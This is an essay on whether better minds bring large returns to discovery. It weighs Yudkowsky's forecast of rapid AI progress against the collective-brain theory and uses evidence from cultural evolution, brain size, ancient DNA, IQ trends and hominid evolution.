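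The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna have developed this idea into the theory of the collective brain. They hold that people who learn from one another work together somewhat as neurons do. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* puts it strongly: an innovation needs a particular innovator no more than a thought needs a particular neuron. Three things determine how inventive a society is:

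- sociality, or how many people learn from one another;
- transmission fidelity, or how accurately they pass on what they know;
- diversity, or how many different ideas and practices they have to combine.

On this theory, large advances come mostly from luck and from combining existing ideas, and people can improve a technology without understanding it. ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019) describes an experiment on that point, in which participants moved weights along the four spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. The researchers concluded that cultural evolution can produce useful new knowledge. *Animal and human innovation* notes that Muthukrishna and Henrich also credit social learning with raising IQ, so in their view culture changes individual ability too.

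### A model of skill and numbers

Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled how a society gains or loses a skill. In every generation, all the learners try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or insight, and the best of them becomes the next teacher. In a larger group, someone is more likely to surpass the teacher.

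Let N be the number of learners, d the amount by which a typical copy falls short, and v the amount by which copies vary. If the copies follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, the best person's skill changes in each generation by an average of

v · (ln N + 0.577) − d

If v is 1 and d is 8, a group needs about 1,700 learners to keep its skill steady. With 4,000 learners it gains about 0.9 units per generation, and with 400 it loses about 1.4.

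The threshold is very sensitive to d. If better memory or teaching halves d to 4, 31 learners are enough instead of 1,700. This supports Hanson's suggestion that a species that copies slightly better could start to accumulate technology. It also means that a small improvement to individual brains can have a huge return when a species is near the threshold, so individual brains still matter under the collective-brain theory. A fall in d has the same effect in the formula whether it comes from better brain hardware or better teaching.

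### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania after the sea isolated it from mainland Australia. He argues that the Tasmanians lost valuable skills over some 8,000 years, probably including how to make bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears, nets and boomerangs. In his account, they had fewer people to learn from and could no longer replace their best makers. If he is right, technology can decline a long way while brains stay the same.

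Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account. Bone points, which disappeared about 4,000 years ago, are the only kind of artefact that archaeologists know the Tasmanians stopped making. Making one involved breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on to weave baskets and build waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, all of which are harder, so they had not lost the ability to learn difficult skills.

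Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the model's assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In small societies, children seem to learn mostly from their parents. When simulated learners copy only a parent, or copy whatever most people do, the size of the group doesn't affect how skilled it becomes.

These objections seriously weaken the Tasmanian case, since bone points are the only loss on Henrich's list that archaeologists have established. The Inughuit of north-west Greenland are a better documented example. According to *Introducing the North Water*, they had no bows, kayaks or fishing spears left when outsiders encountered them in 1817. An explorer counted 140 of them in the 1850s, and another found only about a hundred in the early 1860s. Then about 16 people arrived from Baffin Island and taught them to make bows, kayaks and fishing spears, as well as snow houses with long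 entrance tunnels.

This does not prove that the group lost its tools because it was small. Poor tools may have kept it small, and foreigners also brought epidemics. But the Inughuit became much better hunters without any change to their brains, because a few visitors knew things they did not.

### Fishing tools in the Pacific

Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the tools and scored their complexity by the number of working parts. The science writer Matt Ridley explains that a stick for prying clams off a reef counts as one unit, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever as 16. Groups with more people, up to 275,000 in Hawaii, had more tools and more complex ones.

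Two earlier studies found no such pattern, but they covered mainland peoples and had no data on contact between groups. A village of 200 that trades with its neighbours may share the knowledge of thousands, so its population is a poor measure of how many people it learns from.

Collard and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the same relation among 45 farming and herding societies, even after controlling for the risk of food shortage. But Vaesen and colleagues list eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause, and only two, including Collard's, support an effect of population. In four of the others, only environmental risk mattered. Neither supporting study controlled for specialisation, which is common in larger societies and lets a few people spend years mastering one craft.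 *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* argues that even the Pacific data do not support Henrich's model.

*Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues, 2023) suggests that contact between groups could explain why the results conflict. In its simulation, larger groups invent more tools and lose fewer. With the paper's chosen values, an isolated group of N people ends up with 0.001 · N² tools, so a group of 200 has 40. If that group is connected to a group of 400, it ends up with about 135, even though it receives at most about one visitor every 500 rounds. An isolated group would need nearly 370 people to have as many.

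Two groups of the same size can therefore have very different toolkits, and archaeologists might find no trace of the contact that caused the difference. Undetected contact could explain the cases that don't fit the theory, but because it can explain almost any exception, it also makes the theory hard to refute. The formula works only for small groups, since for Hawaii it would give more than 75 million tools.

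### Group size in the laboratory

Fay, Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had successive generations of participants make paper planes and measured how far they flew. Some participants could learn from one earlier maker, others from two or four. Those with more makers to learn from saw a wider range of planes, including better ones. But flight distances improved over the generations only when participants had a single maker to learn from. That improvement was about as large as the one people made by practising alone.

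Fay and colleagues suggest that several planes at once overloaded people's working memory, so they could not pick out what to copy. If so, the individual brain limits how much a person can gain from a larger society, which supports Yudkowsky's side. But the explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of one simple task with only four makers, so it may not apply to a whole civilisation.

Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, compared how people and simple learning programs performed in a computer task of building virtual artefacts. People's reasoning made an important difference to how much they invented, contrary to the strongest versions of the collective view. But groups also produced more complex artefacts than any isolated individual did.

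### Why chimpanzees do not build civilisations

Yudkowsky repeatedly answers Chollet's arguments by applying them to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's intelligence also depends on its surroundings and is one part of a larger system, but humans still became far more capable. Schools, libraries and laboratories do almost nothing for chimpanzees, so the human brain must contribute something that institutions cannot supply. Writing and science also change little inside the brain, which remains the protected level.

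Chimpanzees have some collective intelligence. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a group in which several animals developed a new technique by exploring and watching one another, and others then learned it. But chimpanzees do not build on such techniques generation after generation as people do.

Yudkowsky also cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with guidance from four chess masters. Their numbers did not make up for Kasparov's greater skill, perhaps because speech connects brains so slowly. But one game is weak evidence, and choosing a chess move leaves little room for the slow accumulation of knowledge that the collective-brain theory is about.

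Vinding replies that the gap between chimpanzees and modern humans is a "zero-to-one" difference. Humans acquired symbolic language and accumulating technology where there had been none, and nobody can take that step again. Much of the gap also opened long after human brains evolved. Early humans could presumably have learned mathematics, but there was nobody to teach them. Crediting the whole gap to better brains therefore exaggerates the return to brain hardware.

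That is a good objection to using the gap as a measurement, but comparable steps could still remain. Every child has to start again because people cannot copy a trained brain, as Yudkowsky points out, but developers can copy a trained program exactly. In Henrich's formula, perfect copying makes d zero, so even a group of one keeps its skills. An AI could gain this advantage without being cleverer than a person.

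Chimpanzees don't benefit from schools, but this doesn't show that schools contributed little to human progress. If discovery depends on brains multiplied by institutions, better institutions add almost nothing when the brain factor is close to zero, as it is for chimpanzees. The credit for human progress then can't be meaningfully divided between brains and institutions.

### What return did better institutions bring?

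One more term in the equation for ideas separates the two kinds of improvement:

rate of progress = δ · s^η · q^γ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here s is the quality of a society's institutions and tools for thinking, and η (eta) is the return to improving them. Writing, printing and scientific journals all raised s. If raising s counts as changing the minds behind growth, then Chollet and Vinding are right that history contains intelligence improving itself. But q, the quality of the individual mind, equals 1 throughout, so history can contain evidence about η and none about γ.

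Even η is hard to estimate, because institutions have no natural unit and improved while population and knowledge also grew. The estimate also depends on the period chosen. Chollet and Vinding emphasise recent decades, when growth was steady or slowing, which suggests modest returns. But industrial economies grew about 60 times as fast as farming ones. If Hanson is right that networks of specialists caused much of that difference, one reorganisation of the collective mind had an enormous return. The collective view therefore does not by itself support gradual change. Vinding grants that growth has sped up sharply before, and his doubts about another speed-up depend on the recent slowdown and on physical limits.

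Those limits would also slow a better individual mind. If research has to wait for power stations or experiments, it matters little whether the ideas came from a better brain or a better university. The collective view weakens Yudkowsky's forecast most here, because his forecast needs the physical parts of the loop to keep up.

Otherwise there is little reason to expect η and γ to be equal. Institutions improve what brains exchange through speech and reading, which are slow. A larger or better-designed mind could change every step of a thought, including which ideas it can understand. High returns to printing or disappointing returns to universities therefore do not imply similar returns to a larger working memory.

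The lessons apply best to AI systems that work together. Programs that divide up tasks and check one another's results form an institution, and the history of human institutions is relevant to how well it would work. A million copies of one program would have two of the three ingredients in the collective-brain theory, because they would be numerous and could share knowledge almost perfectly. They would lack the third, diversity, unless their developers or their experiences made them differ.

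## Did human brains stay the same while growth sped up?

In the equation for ideas, q, the quality of the individual mind, equals 1 for all of history so far. Yudkowsky put the premise more loosely in 2013, writing that "essentially constant human brain architectures" had carried out all known technological progress. He knew of theories that people had kept evolving over the past ten thousand years, but thought any such changes were far too small to alter the brain's basic plan, about 1,250 cubic centimetres of nerve fibres wired into a prefrontal cortex, a visual cortex and so on.

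Few people dispute that the brain's basic plan stayed the same. But the fixed-brain argument also depends on the average brain having worked about equally well throughout, and a brain can get better or worse without gaining or losing parts. If the returns to better minds are high, even a small change in how well the average brain worked (q) could have affected the pace of discovery.

### Size and shape before farming

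Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz scanned 20 fossil skulls of *Homo sapiens* and made digital casts of the inside to find out when the modern braincase appeared (*The evolution of modern human brain shape*, 2018). Brain size was already within today's range 300,000 years ago, but brain shape gradually became rounder after that, approaching the form of living people. According to Neubauer's account in *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, only the fossils younger than 35,000 years are as round as a present-day braincase.

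The brain becomes round shortly before and after birth, when it grows fast and much of its wiring forms, so a change in shape may reflect a change in organisation. But a cast records only the brain's outer surface, and nobody can infer ability from that. The dates are also rough. Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018) mentions four skulls from 120,000 to 115,000 years ago and a later group from 36,000 to 8,000 years ago. That leaves a gap of almost 80,000 years in which the modern shape could have arisen.

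The new brain shape cannot explain why growth sped up with farming or industry, because even the latest possible date for it, about 35,000 years ago, is more than 20,000 years before farming. It does matter for the foraging era, because Hanson's and Kremer's series both begin long before the first *Homo sapiens*. The fixed-brain argument therefore applies only to about the last 35,000 years of the record.

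### Did brains shrink?

Anthropologists have reported since the 1930s that people today have smaller brains than people had in the last Ice Age. To date the decline, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size*, compiled 985 skull volumes covering ten million years. They fitted a line of straight segments to the logarithm of volume, using software to estimate where the slope changed. In the fitted line, the slope changes twice early in the history of the genus *Homo* and a third time about 3,000 years ago, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the third change from 5,000 to 1,000 years ago.

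After the third change, the base-10 logarithm of brain volume falls by 17.16 per million years. Over 3,000 years, this multiplies volume by 10^(−17.16 × 0.003), or 0.89, a loss of 11 percent. Changing the slope by one standard error in either direction gives a loss of 7 to 15 percent.

DeSilva and colleagues suggest that brains could shrink because societies had begun to store knowledge outside people's heads and make decisions in groups. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection might favour less of it once individuals can rely on others. They compare this with ants, whose colonies solve problems that no single ant can. If they are right, better institutions lowered the quality of individual minds, and s and q in the equation moved in opposite directions. This explanation is a hypothesis, however, because the skulls show only when brains shrank.

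Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) argue that the sample is inadequate even for dating the supposed shrinkage. Only 23 of the skulls are between 5,000 and 1,000 years old, and they come from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, where complex societies arose at different times. Another 578 are from the final hundred years, including 165 from Australian hunter-gatherers, who had not gone through the social change said to have caused it. When they averaged the skulls from each century and looked only at modern humans, they found no change near 3,000 years ago and no overall trend. They concluded that brain size had been stable for 300,000 years.

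Their method also has a weakness, because it gives a century represented by one skull as much weight as a century represented by hundreds. DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues raise this objection in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), though they concede that their own sample leans heavily towards recent skulls. They dropped a disputed collection, added others and made a simpler comparison. The 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before 11,700 years ago average 1,458 cubic centimetres and their recent skulls average 1,304, a drop of 154. A larger published sample of 5,288 recent skulls averages 1,349, which reduces the drop to 109. They estimate the decline at 100 to 150 cubic centimetres, or about one standard deviation.

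Comparing two averages avoids having to date the change, but it works only if the fossils are typical of people alive at the time. Smaller bodies explain only a little of the difference. DeSilva and colleagues cite an estimate that a loss of 5 kilograms in body weight would account for 22 cubic centimetres. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also reports large early brains, averaging 1,499 millilitres in 29 skulls from the later part of the last Ice Age. A decline since then seems likely, but its timing and cause are uncertain. A model in *Why did the human brain size evolve* produces a loss of only about 20 grams, some 180,000 years ago, which is far too early to match the skulls.

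It is also unclear how a smaller brain would have affected ability. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ among living people. Losing one standard deviation of size would lower IQ by about 4.5 points if size caused the whole correlation and the same relation held over time, but neither assumption is safe. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities Than Brain* argues against the idea that larger brains bring better technology, noting that technology improved while brains shrank. But population, writing and trade also grew in that period, and they could easily have hidden any loss of ability from smaller brains.

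### Natural selection since the last Ice Age

Ancient DNA can show whether the genes that affect brains have changed, while skulls show only size and shape. Yudkowsky had reason to expect little genetic change, because a new mutation that gives its carriers a 3 percent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread to everyone in a population of 100,000. At 28 years per generation, that is over 21,000 years, far longer than people have farmed. However, most traits depend on thousands of common gene variants, and a trait's average can shift quickly if each variant becomes slightly more or less common.

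Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, looked for such shifts in 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. A variant can become more common because its carriers have more surviving children, or because people who already carry it move in. To separate the two, the geneticists accounted for how closely each person was related to everyone else in the sample, then tested whether knowing when a person lived still helped to predict their variants. This correction removes an otherwise overwhelming trend in the genetic predictor of height.

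Humans kept evolving after farming began. Researchers found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome and estimate at least 3,800 cases in all. The variant for blood group B, for example, rose from almost nothing to about 10 percent in 6,000 years.

For traits that depend on many genes, Akbari and colleagues used polygenic scores. A polygenic score is a sum of a person's genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it correlates with the trait among people alive today.

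| Trait, as researchers measure it today | Average change in the score over 10,000 years, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Brain volume | none detected |

Most of the rise in the first three scores came before about 2,000 years ago. To check whether ancient migrations had produced the rise, the team recalculated the schooling score with weights from studies in East Asia, where migration history was different, and found the same trend. Weights from studies that compare family members also gave a rise, but with much weaker statistical support.

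The anthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, welcomes the finding that selection sped up, which he and others had inferred in 2007 from the genomes of living people. He attributes the speed-up to new ways of life and to population growth. Useful mutations are rare, and a population a hundred times larger has a hundred times as many chances to produce them. On this account economic growth accelerated evolution, so their rising together would not show that better genes had caused growth.

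### Why the scores are weak evidence about past ability

A rise of one standard deviation in a polygenic score predicts a much smaller rise in the trait itself. If a score explains 10 percent of the variance in test results among living people, its correlation with those results is about 0.32. A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score then predicts a rise of 0.23 standard deviations in test results, or about 3.5 IQ points over ten thousand years. Genetic variants the score omits could have made the real change larger, smaller or negative.

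The weights are a further problem because they come from people alive today. Carlson, Rice and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic score accuracy in ancient samples*, note that a modern study can measure only variants that still differ between people, so the score misses any variant that mattered 8,000 years ago but has since died out. Many variants in a score are only markers that people tend to inherit together with the gene that has the effect, and Hawks warns that these patterns of inheritance differ between populations, including past ones. *Population differentiation of polygenic score predictions under stabilizing selection* adds that the effects of genes can vary with environment and with who has children with whom. The scores therefore cannot rank past or present populations by ability.

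No one knows which trait selection favoured, either. There was no schooling for most of the period, and few people could read. The variants that now go with more schooling overlap heavily with those that protect against diabetes and its risk factors, so selection may have acted on how people stored fat, with the schooling score rising as a side effect. Akbari and colleagues split the schooling score into a part linked to cognitive tests and a part linked to everything else, such as persistence, and could not tell which had risen more. Hawks thinks the people who left the most descendants were those who succeeded in crowded farming societies, and that any genes slightly correlated with the choices they made "went along for the ride."

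The timing gives little support to a genetic explanation of industrial growth either. At 0.74 standard deviations per ten thousand years, the intelligence score would have risen by only 0.015 standard deviations in the two centuries after 1800, and the upward trend had mostly faded long before 1800. In Iceland, selection over the past century has lowered the schooling score. The order of events is less clear for farming, because selection continued for thousands of years while farming spread. But farming may well have caused the selection, since it changed diets, diseases and family size.

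### Inherited traits as a cause of growth

Two economic theories nevertheless give inherited traits a role in the Industrial Revolution, though neither requires people to have become more intelligent. In *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth* (2002), the economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav assume that some parents inherit a stronger desire to invest in each child, while others care more about having many children. In a Malthusian economy, the children of the first group earn more, so they can raise more children of their own. Their share of the population rises, the workforce becomes more skilled, and technology improves faster. Eventually education raises earnings so much that everyone invests in it and family sizes fall. The parents who care most about education then have fewer children than others, and selection reverses.

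A small reproductive advantage would be enough to make a preference for investment common. If parents who favour investment have 5 percent more surviving children per generation and always pass on the preference, their share of the population grows from 1 percent to half in about 94 generations, or roughly 2,800 years.

Galor and Moav say that parents could pass the preference on through culture instead of genes. That makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, since nobody can measure past populations' preferences. Galor and Marc Klemp later found some indirect support in the family records of early Quebec, where couples with moderate rather than high fertility had the most descendants several generations later. But Quebec had plenty of empty land, so it was hardly a typical Malthusian society. The ancient DNA fits the theory only in part. The recent reversal in Iceland would be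 expected after family sizes fell, but in the model, selection builds up until industry arrives, and the schooling score had mostly stopped rising some 2,000 years earlier.

In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark used English wills from around 1600 to show that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. There were too few high positions for all of these children, so many moved down the social scale. Clark argues that they spread habits such as patience, hard work and literacy, through culture or perhaps through genes, until these were common enough to support an industrial revolution. As a sign of growing patience, he points to interest rates, which fell from around 10 percent in medieval England to 4 or 5 percent in the eighteenth century.

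The wills are good evidence about family size, but the evidence for the rest of the argument is much weaker. Interest rates also fall when lenders have less reason to fear default or confiscation. Robert Allen, another economic historian, explains Britain's new machines by high wages and cheap coal, which made it profitable to replace workers there earlier than elsewhere. Deirdre McCloskey objects that inherited advantages fade over generations. If children keep half of their parents' lead in some trait, great-grandchildren keep only an eighth.

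McCloskey's point is about the limits on what one successful family can pass on, and it does not rule out a gradual change in the population. Geneticists estimate the change in each generation by multiplying a trait's heritability by the difference between the average parent, counted once per child, and the average adult. With a heritability of 0.3 and a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the average rises by 0.03 standard deviations per generation and by 0.6 over 600 years. Change at Clark's pace is possible in principle, but nobody has observed it. The DNA study shows no sign of a late surge, though it covers a whole region over millennia and might miss a change confined to a few centuries in England.

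Later growth elsewhere was also too fast for genes to explain. Income per head in South Korea rose more than tenfold between 1960 and 2000, which shows that a population can go from poor to rich within two generations, with almost no genetic change. But South Korea was adopting technology that others had already developed, so its growth does not show what it takes to invent that technology.

### Test scores that rose and then fell

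Brains can also change without genetic change. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn showed that Americans had gained about 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, and he later found similar gains in other countries. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from about four million people in 31 countries and found an average rise of 2.8 points per decade from 1909 to 2013, or close to two standard deviations in a century. Under the assumptions used above for the polygenic score, the genetic trend would have added about 0.035 points over a century.

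Better nutrition explains part of the rise. Iodine deficiency in pregnancy damages a child's brain, and American firms began selling iodised salt in 1924. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil (2017) compared military recruits born before and after that date, in places with more and less natural iodine. They estimate that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population, enough to account for roughly a decade of the national rise. Disease mattered too. When a campaign treated hookworm in the American South from about 1910, school attendance and literacy rose most where infection had been worst. Schooling itself also raises scores, by 1 to 5 points for each extra year according to estimates by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018).

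The rise has since reversed in some countries, including Norway, Denmark and Finland. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that Norwegian men's scores on military service tests rose until those born around 1975 and fell among those born later. The same rise and fall appeared between older and younger brothers, who have the same parents, so a change in which families have the most children cannot explain it. Something in the environment must have changed, though researchers disagree about whether it was schooling, reading habits or the way young people approach tests.

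Rising scores do not mean that minds improved by the same amount. Taken literally, they imply that the average person in 1910 would score about 70 by today's norms, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Flynn thought this absurd. The gains were largest on abstract puzzles and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic, so he concluded that people had learned to think in ways that raise test scores. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a child in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but a child today would say that both are mammals.

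Iodine is different because it affects how the brain itself develops. Chemists and doctors used what they had learned to give the next generation healthier brains, which is a real, if modest, case of cognitive reinvestment. This qualifies Yudkowsky's claim that people could not use the gains from science to improve their brain hardware. But iodine only brings deprived brains up to normal. Once every child gets enough, more of it does nothing, so it could not have started a continuing loop.

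The improvement also came too late to start the Industrial Revolution. British growth sped up decades before England had universal schooling and more than a century before anyone sold iodised salt. Growth probably paid for most of the gains in health and education. Growth also didn't speed up when scores rose. Income per head in the United States grew at about 2 percent a year for most of the twentieth century, much as it had in the late nineteenth. That could mean that better minds bring low returns, that researchers' minds had improved much less than the scores, or that ideas were getting harder to find about fast enough to cancel the gain.

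### What small changes would imply about the returns

A critic might use any of these changes to argue that brains were not constant and that the fixed-brain argument therefore fails. But if small improvements in minds did drive growth, the returns to intelligence must be very high.

To see how high γ could be, suppose that the average mind became 5 percent better, on some scale, between the farming and industrial eras. Growth became about 60 times as fast. If better minds caused all of that speedup, then 1.05^γ = 60 and γ is about 84. If they caused a tenth of it on a logarithmic scale, where ten equal shares multiply to 60, they made growth about 1.5 times as fast.

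| Share of the speed-up due to better minds | Speed-up they caused | γ | Effect on progress of doubling q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0 | none |
| 1 percent | 1.04 times | 0.84 | 1.8 times as fast |
| 10 percent | 1.5 times | 8.4 | about 340 times as fast |
| All | 60 times | 84 | about 2 × 10^25 times as fast |

The 5 percent figure is invented, and we shouldn't expect γ to stay the same between a 5 percent improvement and a doubling. The absurd result in the last row is a reason to doubt that a small change in minds could have caused the whole Industrial Revolution. But if such a change played even a minor role, that would imply large returns to intelligence. Anyone who credits industrial growth to slightly more capable people therefore has a strong reason to expect much faster growth from machines far more capable than people.

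By the same arithmetic, the higher Yudkowsky thinks the returns to intelligence are, the less he can assume that small biological changes had a negligible effect on past growth. If γ is 1, he can ignore a 5 percent drift in q, because it changes the pace of discovery by only 5 percent. If γ is 5, the same drift makes discovery 28 percent faster.

That trace would be hard to find. If brains did shrink by a tenth, and q fell in proportion, progress would have slowed by 10 percent with a γ of 1 and by 41 percent with a γ of 5. To produce the 60-fold increase, population, tools and institutions would then have had to speed up growth 67-fold in the first case and 102-fold in the second. Economists cannot measure those other causes well enough to choose between the two figures.

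Salt iodisation is closer to an experiment, because it began at a known date and helped some places much more than others. Economists can use it to estimate what a region gains when its children grow up with healthy brains instead of damaged ones. But no event of this kind has produced brains better than healthy human ones.

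## What differences between species and between people show

If the minds behind economic growth were all about equally good, evidence about γ, the return to better minds, has to come from minds that differ. Chimpanzees and people differ enormously, but only one line of animals has gone from chimpanzee-like brains to science. Differences between people are much smaller, but psychologists and economists can follow thousands of people and count their discoveries.

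### Brains that grew over five million years

Yudkowsky's main evidence from outside economics is the evolution of the hominids, the branch of apes that includes people and their extinct relatives. Early hominids such as *Australopithecus* had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's, while the brain of *Homo sapiens* is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky puts 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had needed ten times as much natural selection as the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first, but it took less time.

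One objection is that these species are arbitrary markers, and that brains may have improved much less over the second interval than over the first. Yudkowsky replies, with what he admits is hand-waving, that brain size grew at a steady or slightly increasing rate, and that tools, campfires and the anatomy of speech seem to have followed the same pattern.

He also argues that if returns had diminished sharply, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have nearly caught up. Many species are poisonous, for example, and none is far ahead of the rest, whereas humans are far ahead in intelligence. This argument is weakened by the fact that humans did have close competitors. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and lived until about 40,000 years ago. The gap between people and the next most intelligent animal is so wide partly because the species in between have died out.

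The growth in brain size supports a better argument. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to muscle or fighting disease. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with less tissue. If extra thinking brings little benefit, natural selection will then favour a smaller brain, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough will use efficient light bulbs to lower the electricity bill rather than add more light. Hominid brains grew while their design improved, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used, at least for survival and reproduction.

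Yudkowsky argues that most of the improvement from *Australopithecus* to humans must have come from changes in the brain's design. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a fourfold enlargement had been enough, it would have happened much sooner. The fossils rule out the idea that people needed a hundred times as much brain as their ancestors, but they do not show what a larger brain of the same design would achieve.

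### Did selection work harder as the problem got harder?

Brains could also have improved at a steady pace even as improvement became harder. Once hominids began to compete mainly by outwitting one another, selection on brains may have become far more intense. If so, each gain may have required more selection than the last, even though it took no more time.

Yudkowsky answers with a result from population genetics. A new mutation that gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and the time it takes to spread is inversely proportional to s. A mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading. If the advantage falls to 0.3 percent, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the spread takes ten times as long. If improvements to the brain had become much less useful to their carriers, brain evolution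 would have slowed drastically.

This limits how far the reproductive benefit of each mutation can have fallen, but how much each mutation improved thinking may have fallen further. If everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, someone only slightly cleverer may have many more children. Yudkowsky concedes that such contests would inflate the rewards for small improvements, and that a machine working on a problem in biology would not get this extra reward.

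Even at its strongest, the argument from the pace of evolution supports one premise of Yudkowsky's forecast, that the next improvement in minds does not become too hard too fast. It does not determine the value of γ, which depends on how much more the improved minds discovered.

### From brain size to a value for γ

One could try to calculate γ by using brain volume as the measure of a mind's quality, q, so that a person has a q of 4 and a chimpanzee a q of 1. The answer depends on how many times faster a person makes discoveries than a chimpanzee would in the same circumstances, which nobody knows.

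| Assumed ratio of discoveries, person to chimpanzee | γ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 |

The ratio may not be finite, since chimpanzees have no science. Brain volume is also the wrong measure if most of the change was in the brain's design. People can also talk and build on one another's knowledge, so part of any ratio is due to culture.

Another comparison suggests that no single value of γ would fit. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to people. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to spaceships. Returns may therefore be small over one range of minds and huge over the next, so a value estimated from one range could produce wrong forecasts for another.

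Vinding argues that people crossed a threshold that nobody can cross again. If so, we may already have covered the huge range. Yudkowsky accepts that people crossed thresholds in sharing knowledge and in the generality of their thought, but doubts that so young a species is already 99 percent of the way over them. He thinks human thought is far from fully general, because some people cannot learn linear algebra however hard they try. This is a reasonable ground for expecting further gains, but it gives no estimate of their size.

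### A lineage that succeeded

People can study the evolution of intelligence only on a planet where it happened. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, we would find ourselves on one of the rare planets where it did, and might wrongly conclude that it evolves easily.

Yudkowsky explains how this distorts the record with an example about locks. Many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks. Most of the locks take ten hours on average, and one takes a hundred. Almost everyone fails. The few who succeed spend about as long on average on the hundred-hour lock as on each of the others, because anyone who took longer ran out of time, so it is impossible to tell from their times which lock was hardest.

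The same reasoning applies to the history of life. If several very improbable steps all happened on a planet, they should be scattered across its whole history. If five such steps were spread at random over four billion years, the chance that a particular one took less than five million years would be only about 0.6 percent. Drawing on work by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky concludes that the step from *Australopithecus* to people was too quick to be one of these. The origin of life or of complex cells is a better candidate.

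That deals with the choice of planet, but not the choice of lineage. Elephants, dolphins, crows and many others evolved fairly large brains but stopped well short of technology. We study the hominids because they went furthest, which also makes them the lineage least likely to show diminishing returns. Our ancestors also had hands that could make tools and lived in groups where they could learn from one another. Their history shows that returns to better brains can stay high for millions of years under favourable conditions, but not that they usually do.

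Yudkowsky expects engineers to find the route to human intelligence easier than natural selection did. Selection cannot plan ahead, so it has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, which is useless until nearly complete. He also thinks a project that had taken eighty years to build the equivalent of *Homo erectus* would be very unlikely to need another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because the second step took evolution much less time than everything before it. But the steps that are easy for engineers may differ from those that were easy for evolution. A machine can be superhuman at chess without being on the way to human intelligence, so machines need not acquire abilities in the order that animals did.

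### Christiano's reply

In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known answer to the argument from chimpanzees and people. He expects AI to transform the economy with some warning, so that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. He expects this because before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, because they are only slightly worse than people in evolutionary terms but have had almost none of our effect on the world.

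Christiano answers that natural selection favoured whatever helped each chimpanzee leave offspring in its surroundings, not technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at inventing things could therefore have gone unused for a long time. When circumstances changed and those abilities began to help individuals reproduce, they improved quickly. But AI developers aim for usefulness throughout, so they should adopt such changes as soon as they can, and usefulness should rise more smoothly.

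Alexander compares the chimpanzees' situation to that of a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. A company that had cared about sales from the start could not see such a jump.

This is a strong objection to using the history of hominids to predict a sudden jump, but it does not imply that better minds bring low returns. Christiano's explanation requires that a few simple changes to a brain can make an enormous difference to what its owner achieves, which is what a high γ over that range would mean. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the gains will arrive gradually.

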